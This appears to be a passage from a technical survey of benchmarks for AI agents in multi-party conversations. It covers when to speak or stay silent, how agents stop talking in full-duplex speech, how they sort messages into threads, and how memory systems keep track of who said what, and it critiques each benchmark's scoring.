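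Each judgment also concerns one message on its own. Participants wrote roughly 11 messages per conversation, with a median length of 67 words. The median conversation had 52 turns, and the median turn had 10 words. An agent that delivered all 11 messages at their ideal moments would probably write more than the people did, but PITCH would still give it a perfect score because the scoring doesn't limit how often an agent speaks.

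PITCH also provides little evidence on whether an agent would hold back a message that nobody needs. The participants wrote the messages to be useful, and they marked "do not surface" in only 44 of their 1,091 judgments (4%).

The sample is small and rather uniform. Many participants came from universities or through personal contacts, and the research conversations are mostly about computing. All the conversations are in English, among people of roughly equal standing, largely in the United States. Groups that include a manager or a parent might well want something different. At least half of the planning conversations involved only two people, so they become multi-party only when the agent joins. The 384 messages come from just 35 conversations, but the study's confidence intervals treat each message as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

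### Other definitions of the right moment

*ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses windows, for an agent that follows conversations between staff and customers and triggers software actions. A language model sets these windows after reading the whole conversation, including later turns, without asking the participants what they would have welcomed. The main timing score gives full credit to anything the agent does before the window closes, so speaking at turn 8 would pass. A separate error rate counts actions outside the window. Rewarding early action makes sense for opening a form in the background, but much less for sending a message that three people have to read.

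Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, define the right moment by a breakdown in the group's work. A breakdown is a state in which the group may lose progress or shared understanding unless someone steps in. They list eight kinds:

- conflict
- uncertainty
- a plan that lacks details
- a forgotten constraint
- drift from the goal
- a discussion that goes round in circles
- one-sided participation
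- a risky commitment

The agent should still stay silent if the group is already fixing the problem. Under this definition, it should not send the tax message while the friends are happily comparing flats. It would need to send the message if they were about to book a flat that the tax pushed over their agreed budget.

The correct answers in ProACT come mostly from language models. Several models labelled points in GitHub software discussions and recorded meetings as calling for speech or silence. Two PhD students reviewed the disputed and unclear cases and kept 694, but no person reviewed the labels on the other 1,750 real examples. Yang and her co-authors then added 800 synthetic conversations in which a model had planted a breakdown and written the last message so that it called for a response. Because the need is planted, the right moment to speak is known exactly. *Jarvis* (2026) does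 something similar with planted facts for a spoken agent. The 3,244 examples are half speech and half silence. Since every synthetic example contains a breakdown, about half of the speech cases are probably artificial, and an agent might do well partly by recognising the artificial style.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Nano judge whether each action was appropriate instead of scoring agents against these labels, and its verdicts often contradicted them. With the ProACT method, GPT-5.4 stayed silent at about 28% of the turns labelled for speech, and the judge accepted 83.5% of those silences. It also spoke at 39.3% of the turns labelled for silence, yet the judge found its behaviour appropriate in 89.6% of those cases. Its balanced accuracy against the labels would be only about 66%. The researchers attribute the accepted silences to people already solving the problem themselves. That is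 plausible, but by their own definition it would make those labels wrong.

*GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores the type of intervention as well as the moment. Its dataset, MUIR, has 2,500 segments from nearly 50 real group chats. At the end of each segment, the agent either stays silent or chooses one of five types of intervention: emotional support, a suggestion, a factual correction, background knowledge, or easing the tone. GPT-4o read long stretches of chat and marked where an agent should step in and why. A segment counts as calling for speech if one of these marks falls within its last five messages, so the timing is accurate only to within five messages. Three people then corrected the labels of the 500 test segments. The labels deliberately favour speaking because a later stage of the system can still hold a message back.

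GPT-4o chose the right type of intervention on this test 87% of the time, almost as often as people did (89%). It was right about whether to speak at all only 58% of the time, compared with 86% for people and 59% for random guessing. Five of the six labels mean speaking, so the 59% for random guessing implies that about 64% of the test segments call for speech. An agent that always spoke would therefore have been right more often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the first version of the test's answers, but it could see the messages that came afterwards when it did so, which may partly explain why it failed to reproduce them.

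Shen and colleagues attribute the large models' low scores to caution, whereas Wang and colleagues found the opposite fault. The two studies differ in their standards as well as their models. In MUIR, the marked interventions are about six messages apart on average, and an agent that waits for a better moment loses points. The small model Qwen3-4B reached 83% after training on 2,000 of these segments, so the standard can be learned. Nobody asked the chat members whether they wanted an agent to speak that often.

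## Starting, staying silent and stopping in live speech

In a text chat, each message arrives complete and labelled with its author's name. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Kasia are talking in a car, with the agent on the loudspeaker. The agent receives a single stream of sound and has to work out where one remark ends, whether the next voice belongs to somebody new, and whether a silence means the speaker has finished or is trying to think of a word.

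People also talk at the same time. In the AMI design meetings, speech overlapped 24.5% of the time according to Shih and colleagues, and for 14.6% of speech time according to *BEARING* (2026), a study of who is talking to whom. Speech recognisers handle overlap badly. In *MS-Bench* (2026), a test of recognisers on recordings with several speakers, the systems picked up 71% to 93% of overlapped speech but attributed only 31% to 63% of it to the right person. An agent may therefore pick up "the second" from overlapping speech without knowing that Ruth said it.

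The agent also has to listen while it speaks, which is called full-duplex conversation. An agent replying in text can check the chat before posting. But if Ruth says "found it, runs till one" while the agent is speaking, the agent can only stop talking, and only if it heard her over its own voice.

### Tests built around one user

*Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested two systems in five-minute conversations with 11 people, mostly the researchers and their colleagues. The systems were Moshi, an open full-duplex model, and a cascade, a chain of separate programs that detect speech, transcribe it, write a reply and read it aloud. To judge the timing, the researchers trained a model on telephone calls between two people. Every 40 milliseconds it predicts whether the current speaker will go on, the listener will backchannel, the turn will change, somebody will interrupt, or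 nobody will speak. Moshi often interrupted when this model rated an interruption unlikely. When the user interrupted, Moshi mostly kept talking, while the cascade stopped more often. Both systems sometimes failed to answer a user who had finished, and both rarely backchannelled.

In a two-person call, only one other person can take the next turn. In a car with four participants, the trained model can predict that Ruth is about to finish, but that prediction isn't enough to decide whether the agent should speak.

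*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests how an agent reacts when somebody talks over it. The benchmark plays synthetic speech while the agent is answering and classifies the agent's reaction. The table shows how often three commercial systems from that time reacted correctly.

| What happens while the agent is speaking | Correct reaction | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | Amazon Nova Sonic |
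|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts with a new request | Respond to it | 78% | 33% | 24% |
| The user says "uh-huh" or similar | Carry on | 70% | 93% | 98% |
| The user talks to another person | Carry on | 2% | 99% | 90% |
| A stranger talks in the background | Carry on | 4% | 30% | 98% |

GPT-4o Realtime fell silent about a fifth of a second after any of these sounds began. That made it the best at yielding to interruptions, but it also replied to 91% of the remarks the user made to someone else. Nova Sonic, by contrast, talked through most real interruptions.

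Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used actors instead of synthetic speech. Their benchmark, HumDial-FDBench, grew out of a competition and covers five kinds of interruption, such as a change of topic or a request to stop. It also covers four situations in which the agent should stay silent, such as when a speaker pauses mid-sentence or a third person makes a remark. Systems were better at handling interruptions than at staying silent. Gemini 2.5 scored 79.8 out of 100 on interruptions and 36.5 on staying silent.

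These tests assume one designated user, so in a group they can score the wrong behavior as correct. Suppose Omar asks the agent whether the metro still runs, and Ruth answers him while the agent is speaking. If Omar is the designated user, Ruth's answer counts as background speech and the agent passes the test by continuing to talk. In the group, it should stop because Ruth has answered the question.

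### A conversation that belongs to everyone

Duplex-MPE, by Ma and colleagues, has no designated user, so anyone in the room can ask the agent, called Aria, for help, mention a fact it will need later, or make its answer unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 wrote the scripts for 2,000 scenarios, 1,500 with three people and 500 with four, and a speech synthesiser read out each line separately. Each scenario lasts about 100 seconds and comes in two versions, one in which the main request names Aria and one in which Aria has to infer from context that the request is for it.

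Every turn has a label that determines what Aria should do. The examples come from a scenario in which four classmates choose a place to go.

| Label | Kind of turn | Example | Aria should |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | An open request to Aria | One classmate asks Aria which of three places is cheapest per person | Answer |
| N1 | A mention of Aria | Another says this is why they keep Aria around | Stay silent |
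| N2 | A remark to another person or device | Someone asks Siri about the bus | Stay silent |
| N3 | A remark to nobody in particular | Someone mutters about having eleven dollars until Friday | Stay silent |
| N4 | A question to Aria that a person then answers or withdraws | Someone asks whether the taco place takes cards, then remembers paying by card there | Start answering, then stop |

Each scenario has exactly one T request. It is never the first turn, and more conversation always follows it, so an agent can't use the end of the recording to identify it.

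Each run begins with half a minute of spoken instructions telling Aria to respond only when someone speaks directly to it. The conversation then plays with half a second of silence between ordinary turns. After the T request, playback waits up to five seconds for Aria to start and, if it does, up to a minute for it to finish. After an N4 question, playback waits three seconds and then plays the person's answer, even if Aria is still talking.

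Ma and colleagues compute four scores, each from a different set of cases:

- Fresh responses: of all 2,000 T requests, the share after which Aria, silent when the request ended, starts speaking within five seconds.
- Answer accuracy: of the T requests after which Aria is speaking at all, the share that it answers correctly.
- Silence: of the 20,360 turns labelled N1, N2 or N3, the share during which Aria says nothing or gives only a brief acknowledgement.
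- Stopping: of the N4 events in which Aria waits for the question to end, starts within three seconds and is still talking when the person answers, the share in which it is silent two seconds later and remains so until the person has finished.

An acknowledgement such as "Got it" passes the silence test, but an equally short reply such as "Nine dollars" fails because it answers a question. Claude Opus 5 made these decisions, and human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked.

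The results below are for the version in which the T request names Aria. The last column shows how often a system was speaking after the request, including when it had started before the request ended.

| System | Fresh responses | Answer accuracy | Silence | Stopping | Speaking after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 94.8% | 45.3% | 92.7% | 56.3% | 95.5% |
| Moshika-RL-Seamless | 87.8% | 2.0% | 47.5% | 5.6% | 99.3% |
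| Realtime-Venus-Audio | 83.2% | 23.4% | 60.3% | 36.3% | 91.1% |
| Voila | 80.2% | 1.2% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 80.5% |
| PersonaPlex | 75.6% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.3% | 99.0% |
| Moshi | 63.4% | 1.4% | 27.5% | 19.0% | 81.5% |
| FLM-Audio | 53.9% | 0.1% | 39.6% | 0.8% | 95.1% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.5% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 6.5% | 4.3% |

MiniCPM-o 4.5 leads on everything except stopping, but it answered only 865 of the 2,000 requests correctly, or 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the transcripts with speaker labels, answered about 86% of all the named requests correctly. MiniCPM-o also intruded on about 1,490 turns across the 2,000 conversations, or 0.75 per conversation, which people in a real car would notice.

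Response rate alone would rank PersonaPlex above MiniCPM-o, 99.0% to 95.5%, but PersonaPlex was speaking after nearly every request because it spoke nearly all the time. It stayed silent in only 840 of the 20,360 turns that called for silence. FLM-Audio was already talking when 824 of its 1,901 requests ended, and it answered only 2 of the 1,901 correctly. Freeze-Omni did fairly well at staying silent because it hardly ever spoke.

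### Why there is no total

Ma and colleagues don't combine the four scores because, they argue, success on one can't make up for failure on another. A simple average would give Voila 64% and Realtime-Venus-Audio 51%, even though Voila answered only about 20 requests correctly and Realtime-Venus-Audio about 427. Voila's lead would come from staying silent and stopping, which are of little use in an agent that almost never answers correctly.

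HumDial publishes a total score, weighted 40% on interruptions, 40% on ignoring irrelevant speech and 20% on speed. The entry HelloWorld scored 51.3 on interruptions, against 75.9 for the organisers' baseline system. But HelloWorld was the fastest system in the ranking, so its total of 55.0 was close to the baseline's 56.4. Gemini 2.5 and Unity Squad had even closer totals, at 62.3 and 61.6, although Unity Squad was about 15 points better at ignoring irrelevant speech and 11 points worse at interruptions. A group would probably prefer Unity Squad and a single user would probably prefer Gemini, so no fixed set of weights suits both.

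### Seventy-six stopping events

Keeping the scores separate still leaves a problem, because each system has its own denominator for stopping. A system is scored on an N4 event only if it started answering at the right time and has not yet finished. The table follows two systems through the same 1,911 events.

| | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Already speaking when the question began | 6 | 1,599 |
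| Started speaking during the question | 61 | 124 |
| Started within three seconds after the question | 1,751 | 188 |
| Of these, still speaking when the person answered | 1,661 | 76 |
| Of these, stopped in time | 935 | 1 |

PersonaPlex's stopping score of 1.3% is one success in 76. In the version with unnamed requests it was 2 in 66, or 3.0%, so one extra success more than doubled the score. The score also leaves out the 1,723 events in which PersonaPlex talked over the person asking the question, arguably a worse fault than failing to stop.

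PersonaPlex scores badly even with the exclusion, but the exclusion could make another system look better than it is. An agent that talked through 1,811 of the questions and stopped correctly in the other 100 would get a stopping score of 100%, well ahead of MiniCPM-o's 56%.

The condition is reasonable because an agent that never started talking can't stop, and counting such cases as successes would reward silence. Dividing by all 1,911 events would give MiniCPM-o and Voila the same score, 49%, instead of their published 56% and 91%. But it would also penalise an agent that said "yes, it does" and finished before the person spoke. There may be no single good denominator. Ma and colleagues publish the counts, so readers can see how much of each system's behaviour the score covers.

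*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It tests eight conversational actions, such as waiting, stopping and recovering after an interruption. It first checks whether a system takes the right action at the right moment, and then whether its later behaviour fits that action. For example, an agent that pauses for an interruption should take account of what the person said when it resumes. The follow-through rate covers only the cases that passed the first check, so a system that rarely takes the right action could still score well on it.

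Duplex-MPE's stopping test is also lenient. An agent has two seconds to stop even if the person's answer lasts only one, so it can talk over all of "it runs till one" and pass. Because stopping is correct in every scored event, an agent that stopped at any sound, even a cough or an "uh-huh", would get full marks. GPT-4o Realtime's results in Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 show that such systems exist. A fair test of stopping in a group would mix answers that make the agent's reply unnecessary with backchannels that don't.

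### With and without the agent's name

The paired versions of each scenario test whether a system behaves differently when a request names it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading transcripts, responded to 94.7% of requests that named Aria and 30.4% of those that didn't. The unnamed requests contain other cues. In the classmates' scenario, instead of using the name, the speaker remarks that the listener has been keeping track of all three prices. Human reviewers checked 50 unnamed requests and agreed that all of them were for Aria, so Gemini missed many requests that people could recognise. It may have been overcautious because its instructions told it to respond only when someone spoke directly to it.

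None of the eight speech systems showed a significant difference in how often it spoke after the named and unnamed versions. MiniCPM-o spoke after both versions in 1,812 of the 2,000 pairs, after only the named version in 98, and after only the unnamed version in 74. If the name had no effect, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 98 to 74 about 8% of the time. For the other seven systems, the split was even more consistent with chance.

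This result could mean that the systems infer the addressee from context so well that they don't need the name. It could also mean that they don't recognise the name as a cue at all, and are about as likely to speak whoever the request is for.

Comparing how models respond to requests to Aria and requests to others helps show whether they can tell who is being addressed. PersonaPlex spoke after 99% of the requests to Aria but also intruded on about 95% of the requests to other people and devices, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. Moshi was nearly as indiscriminate. MiniCPM-o spoke after 95.5% of the requests to Aria and intruded on only 4.0% of the requests to others, so it seems to have inferred the addressee from context.

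The timing of the playback could also explain MiniCPM-o's results, however. After an ordinary turn, the next person speaks half a second later, but a T request is followed by up to five seconds of silence. An agent that started talking after one second of silence would respond to every T request, named or unnamed, and stay quiet after almost every other turn, even if it understood nothing. MiniCPM-o does understand some of the conversation, since it answered 43% of all the requests correctly, but that doesn't show that understanding prompts it to speak. Leaving equally long pauses after some remarks between people would test this.

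### Synthetic voices

Every person in Duplex-MPE speaks with one of four synthetic voices, and the people never talk over one another. Reviewers found all 1,282 of the clips they checked intelligible. Real meetings are harder to transcribe. Shih and colleagues measured a speech recogniser's word error rate at 6.6% on their own synthetic conversations and 21.7% on AMI meeting recordings.

Distinct voices also make it easier to tell who is speaking. Shih and colleagues repeated part of MP-Bench with similar voices, using Covo-Audio, the real-time system that had scored best on comprehension. It answered 20 of 50 questions correctly when the voices were distinct and 2 of 50 when they were similar. The sample is small, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests memory and reasoning across several speakers, includes cases where the facts an agent needs occur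 only in overlapping background speech.

For these reasons the scores in Duplex-MPE are probably higher than the same systems would get in a real room. However, synthetic speech may make it harder to tell who is being addressed. People often turn towards the person they are addressing, which changes the sound. Lin and colleagues imitated this by making remarks to others quieter and adding faint echoes. Lines synthesised one at a time with a fixed voice give an agent few such clues.

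### Closed systems

All eight systems in Duplex-MPE have public weights, so it contains no results for the voice products that most people use. This is partly because the test needs a system that decides for itself when to speak, and many commercial services leave that decision to a separate mechanism. According to *People Making Conversation* (2026), a study of how naturally speech models converse, GPT Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice rely on the provider's server to detect when the user has stopped talking, and GPT Realtime's documented default is half a second of silence.

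A live speech service such as Gemini Live tends to speak only after it hears speech. *EgoVoice* (2026) tested assistants with people who worked on physical tasks largely in silence. Gemini Live spoke an average of 0.25 times per session, compared with 4.85 for MiniCPM-o 4.5. In a group, the same mechanism would make the assistant speak too often, since a remark from anyone could trigger a reply.

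MP-Bench included closed services, but in its game their choices between speaking and staying silent were near chance, even when they were told that several people might be speaking. With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Live gave appropriate answers to 85% of the requests that named it, up from 37%, but the accuracy of its choices between speech and silence stayed at 48%. MP-Bench counts only words that begin after the recording ends, so it can't detect an agent that talks over people or fails to stop. DuplexAct covers stopping and includes four closed models, but its scenarios have only one user.

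Newer closed systems may behave differently. GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time, became available to developers on 10 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Five days later, *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) introduced a successor to the Gemini models in MP-Bench. Neither model appears in Duplex-MPE, MP-Bench or DuplexAct.

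## Following threads and remembering who said what

An agent that starts and stops at the right moments can still misunderstand what people mean. In the Porto chat, it has to connect "the second" with Kasia's question about the flats. If Omar asks a week later who objected to the first flat, it has to remember that Ruth did.

### Sorting messages into threads

Conversation disentanglement is the sorting of mixed messages into threads. Researchers had studied it for over a decade when *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues, 2018) introduced a labelled dataset much larger than earlier ones. It has 77,563 messages, nearly all from the Ubuntu support channel. Annotators linked each message to whatever it answers, or to itself if it opened a new topic, and these links determine the threads.

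Without the thumbs-up, the Porto chat has eight messages. The first, fourth, seventh and eighth are about Omar's journey, and the other four are about the flats. Three scores compare a system's threads with the true ones:

- One-to-one overlap pairs each predicted thread with a different true thread, in the way that gives the most shared messages, and reports those as a share of all messages.
- Exact match is an F-score that gives credit only for threads with all the right messages and no others.
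- Variation of information measures how uncertain somebody who knows one grouping would still be about the other.

With n messages, and H standing for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the third score is

score = 1 − (H(true | predicted) + H(predicted | true)) ÷ log n

Suppose system A makes one mistake, linking Ruth's "the second" to Omar's flight time. Kasia's remark about Ghent is a reply to Ruth, so it ends up in the wrong thread too. System B links every message to the one before it, which puts all eight messages in one thread.

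| | Correct links | One-to-one overlap | Variation of information | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, one wrong link | 7 of 8 | 75% | 60% | 0% |
| System B, a single thread | 4 of 8 | 50% | 67% | 0% |

System A is plainly better, but variation of information favours B and exact match rates them equally. On the Ubuntu test data, a rule like B's also gets a respectable score for variation of information:

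| | One-to-one overlap | Variation of information | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link each message to the previous one | 27.6% | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| Earlier rule based on timing and names | 53.7% | 80.6% | 8.9% |
| Best model, a vote of ten neural networks | 76.0% | 91.5% | 38.0% |
| Agreement between annotators | 83.8% | 95.0% | 49.5% |

Even when two people sorted the same log into threads, only about half of their threads matched exactly, partly because one disputed link can merge two conversations. A rule based on timing and names had already produced 930,000 conversations, which many researchers used to train dialogue models. Kummerfeld and colleagues found that about 80% of those conversations were missing messages or contained extra ones.

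Later studies used the same channel. According to *Online Conversation Disentanglement with Pointer Networks* (2020), the median reply answers a message three places back, but the average distance is seven or eight because some replies answer much earlier messages. *Findings on Conversation Disentanglement* (2021) goes beyond judging one pair of messages at a time by matching several messages to their likely parents together, which helps to settle conflicting links. *Structural Characterization for Dialogue Disentanglement* (2021) reported the best result on the Ubuntu data up to then. These results come from a technical support channel and may not apply to friends planning a trip. Benchmarks from 2026 test thread tracking indirectly, by asking about facts spread across different threads.

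### Why memory built for one user fails in a group

A busy group can write more than a model can read at once, so developers often give an agent a memory system that extracts short facts from the messages, stores them, and fetches those that seem relevant to a question. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang and colleagues identify two assumptions in current systems that do not hold in a group.

The first problem is that a new statement replaces an older one that conflicts with it. If Ruth writes on Monday that she wants to stay near the river and Omar writes on Wednesday that he wants to stay near the station, a system built for one user may treat this as a change of mind and discard Ruth's preference, although she never changed it.

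The second assumption is that a user ID only separates one person's data from another's. With a separate store for each friend, the agent has no record of what they decided together. With a single store for the chat, it can lose track of who prefers what. The agent would have to store the user ID with each fact and use it when searching for facts.

Owolabi (2026), in *SocialMemBench*, adds that many systems file a statement under the person who made it. If Ruth mentions that Omar hates ground-floor flats, the system may record this as a fact about Ruth. A search for Omar's preferences would then miss it.

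The asker matters too, as with Ruth and Omar each asking when to be at the airport. Yang and colleagues put this into a formula:

answer = f(question, asker, memory)

The agent needs to know who is asking so that it can work out what "my flight" refers to, interpret words that people use differently, and decide which stored facts matter. Its answer also becomes part of the conversation and updates its memory, so it could later recall a mistake as fact.

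### Answers that depend on the asker

GroupMemBench tests this formula on 120,000 workplace messages, 30,000 each for technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. GPT-5 wrote the messages as six to eighteen simulated people in each domain. A program first chose who would write, in which project and in reply to what. It also planted complications, such as factual mistakes, disagreements and 352 reversals of earlier decisions.

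The benchmark compares memory systems with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. GPT-5 answers the question using what each system retrieves.

| Type of question | What the agent must do | BM25 | Hindsight (best memory system overall) | Best of all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Combine facts from distant messages or threads | 40.1% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
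| Knowledge update | Follow a decision that changed | 25.2% | 17.8% | 27.1% |
| Term ambiguity | Match the asker's word to another role's word | 14.2% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| User-implicit | Work out who "I" is | 40.8% | 40.8% | 46.9% |
| Temporal | Reason about dates | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Abstention | Refuse when the chat has no answer | 78.0% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| All questions | | 43.2% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

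No system did well on every type of question. HippoRAG scored 39.7% overall but 27.1% on knowledge-update questions, where Hindsight did worse than plain keyword search. Mem0 had the best abstention score but answered under 5% of the knowledge-update questions correctly. Yang and colleagues think it abstains well because it stores little.

One of their examples shows how memory systems lose information. A compliance officer asks which teams' agreement he needs on formatting rules. The answer, Finance and Data Engineering, is in one of his own messages. BM25 found that message. Mem0 had reduced several messages to the name of a project phase, and the model guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". HippoRAG fetched similar requests from other people, and the model merged their lists, adding teams the officer had not asked for.

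Depending on the system, 41% to 79% of questions that had an answer were answered wrongly because the system failed to fetch the right message, and only 7% to 24% were answered wrongly after it had fetched it. On questions involving ambiguous terms, accuracy mostly stayed below 40% even when the system had the right message. For example, an engineer may write "PPO", the name of a training method, where a manager writes "alignment", and a model can find the message without recognizing that the two terms mean the same thing.

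### Why the scores are so low

A model wrote the chats in GroupMemBench, which limits what its scores can show. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the chats close to real ones on most qualities, but a program had already set how often people would disagree or change course and given each person a distinct tone and style. The results show how systems handle these difficulties when they arise, but not how often real teams face them.

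Second, the benchmark contains only questions that a retrieval baseline failed. If the baseline answers a draft question correctly, a model rewrites it to be harder and the baseline tries again. In an invented example with selection but no rewriting, researchers draft 100 questions, the baseline answers 70 correctly, and they keep the other 30. A system that answers 67 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 correctly scores 85% on the full set but 60% on the published one. The filter would also keep a question whose reference answer is wrong, since the baseline would fail that too.

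The 46.0% therefore doesn't measure the share of ordinary group questions that today's best memory system would answer. But the filter is a poor explanation for how well BM25 did against the memory systems. It should have hurt keyword search at least as much as the others, because the baseline that had to fail was itself a retrieval system. BM25 still finished second, only 20 correct answers behind Hindsight out of 715 questions. It also costs almost nothing to set up, while the memory systems cost between $0.31 and $51.04 per domain.

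### Group rules, exceptions and people who leave

EverMemBench, by Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, takes a broader view of group memory. It follows five invented company projects through a simulated year, with 51,023 turns and 2,400 questions. Three groups of three tasks cover:

- Recall, such as giving the link to somebody's final document and not to the draft from two days earlier.
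- Awareness, such as remembering that a 25% discount needs approval when a colleague urgently asks for a contract offering one.
- Profiles, such as drafting an update in a particular person's usual style.

*Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) warns that a single score for one of these groups can combine different abilities, such as finding a message and applying a rule. The results of *RippleMem* (2026), a newer memory system, support this. It beat competing systems on seven of the nine tasks, but not on imitating a person's style or inferring their skills, which test personalisation more than knowledge of who said what.

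Sources disagree about EverMemBench's best-known result, the accuracy on questions that combine several messages. The paper's abstract reports 26% "even with oracle evidence", meaning that the model received the right messages. Owolabi, citing the later conference version, reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 26.5% with the whole conversation and 88.4% with only the right messages. Owolabi's account seems more plausible because it fits GroupMemBench, where most errors also came from failing to find the evidence.

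SocialMemBench moves from workplaces to friends, families, clubs and neighbours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote chats for 43 groups of 4 to 30 people, 7,355 turns in all, and a person reviewed each of the 1,031 questions. Nine question types include three that a test for one user would have no reason to ask:

- Attribution: which member expressed a particular view, when two could plausibly have done so.
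- Norm against individual: whether a group rule applies to everyone. In one group, people raise problems in the chat before they contact the council, but not every member may accept this.
- Departed member: what the group knew about somebody who has since left.

The table shows average scores from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions in every row.

| What the model works from | Attribution | Norm against individual | Departed member | All nine types |
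|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.370 |
| Original messages found by search | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.346 |
| Graphiti | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.178 |
| LangMem | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.162 |
| Mem0 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| Cognee | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.120 |
| Subject-Mem | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.321 |

Subject-Mem, Owolabi's own experimental system, files each fact under the person it describes. It scores far higher on attribution than the four existing frameworks, so the way they store facts probably causes much of their difficulty with attribution. A second experimental system, which records who dissented from a decision, scored 0.70 on questions about group decisions, against 0.57 to 0.62 for the frameworks, but only 0.214 overall.

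The departed-member scores are weak evidence because they rest on ten questions from four groups. Graphiti's score of zero is consistent with its design, though, because it merges records about people, and later messages can overwrite its stored information about someone who has left the group.

The low totals also reflect the small, old model that answered the questions. Owolabi chose it so that clever reasoning would not hide gaps in memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had written the chats, scored 0.95 when it read them in full, so the questions are answerable. GroupMemBench doesn't show this for its own questions.

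### Memory for voices

In speech, an agent has to recognise who is talking before it can remember who said what. *MSI-Bench* has 1,152 short scenes, half in English and half in Mandarin, with two or three speakers. Each scene ends with a request to the agent, which passes only if its reply meets every criterion. The best results were 66.8% in English, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 54.5% in Mandarin, by GPT Realtime 2.1.

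One of its six patterns, scope tracking, separates constraints that apply to everyone from those that apply to one person. Suppose Omar says they have to leave the flat by ten on Sunday, and Kasia says she can't eat gluten. If Ruth then asks the agent to order breakfast, everyone's should arrive before ten, but only Kasia's should be gluten-free. In another pattern, speakers interleave their requests and corrections, and the agent has to remember who made each one.

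| English scenes passed | Scope tracking | Interleaved requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1, highest reasoning setting | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, the best open model | 15.6% | 27.1% |

No model passed more than 20% of the English cases that put the necessary facts in background speech. To separate mishearing from poor reasoning, the researchers replaced the sound with transcripts that named each speaker. Gemini gained at most 10 points, while the open models Gemma and MiMo-Audio gained 21 to 44, so the open models' main problem was hearing who said what. But the researchers ran this comparison only on two patterns, about permission and confidentiality, so it doesn't show why models fail at scope tracking.

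MSI-Bench scenes last only 6 to 12 lines. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VoxPolyBench, which tests memory over 8 to 12 sessions with the same people. Its 18 scenarios, in settings such as meetings, homes and cars, contain 18.9 hours of synthetic speech and 1,527 questions. Some answers depend on who asks, and others on who said what to whom.

The ten existing systems in the comparison received the true speaker of every remark. Even so, one of them, MemVerse, scored only 38 out of 100 on questions whose answer depends on the asker and 32 on who said what to whom, compared with 85 on finding and combining facts and 87 on facts that change. Jia and colleagues' own system, VoxPolyMem, recognises people by voice and records the speaker and addressees of each remark. It scored 76 on questions that depend on the asker and 88 on who said what to whom. Its overall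 score was 85, about 24 points above the best existing system.

The recorded speaker and addressee links explain only part of that lead. In a version without the final round of training, removing the links lowered the overall score from 84.0 to 78.6, still 17 points above the nearest rival. The comparison also favours VoxPolyMem because its designers planned the benchmark's scenarios around events that list speakers and addressees, fields that VoxPolyMem stores. On real recordings of AMI meetings, its voice recognition assigned 87.9% of speech to the right person, but only when it was given the start and end of each utterance.

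### What each test counts as group memory

The five benchmarks all claim to test memory in groups, but they ask about different things.

| Benchmark | Answer can depend on who asks | Asks who was addressed | Facts that change | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | yes | no | yes | no |
| EverMemBench | no | no | yes | group rules only |
| SocialMemBench | no | no | yes | yes |
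| MSI-Bench | yes | no | within one scene | yes |
| VoxPolyBench | yes | yes | yes | no |

A system could do well on EverMemBench and still give Ruth and Omar the same time to be at the airport. SocialMemBench also tests whether a system can tell what one member knows about another, and MSI-Bench tests whether it can tell what it may reveal to a particular listener, which are separate abilities.

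Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAKERMEM-R1*, ran the same systems on the three text benchmarks. Their own system, SpeakerMem-R1, stores the original messages along with facts derived from them, and each fact has a source and an owner. If Alice says that Bob has agreed, Alice is the source and Bob is the owner. The table shows the share of correct answers with GPT-5.6-luna as the only language model.

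| System | GroupMemBench | SocialMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46.2% | 30.0% | 56.3% |
| HippoRAG | 27.1% | 61.3% | 57.6% |
| Mem0 | 20.3% | 14.0% | 24.4% |
| SpeakerMem-R1 | 42.7% | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| Whole conversation | not feasible | 71.3% | not feasible |

Keyword search beats HippoRAG by 19 points on GroupMemBench but trails it by 31 on SocialMemBench. SocialMemBench was designed to be hard for keyword search. It excludes any question that keyword search could answer, and most of its facts come out through people's behaviour or complaints. The ranking of memory systems therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

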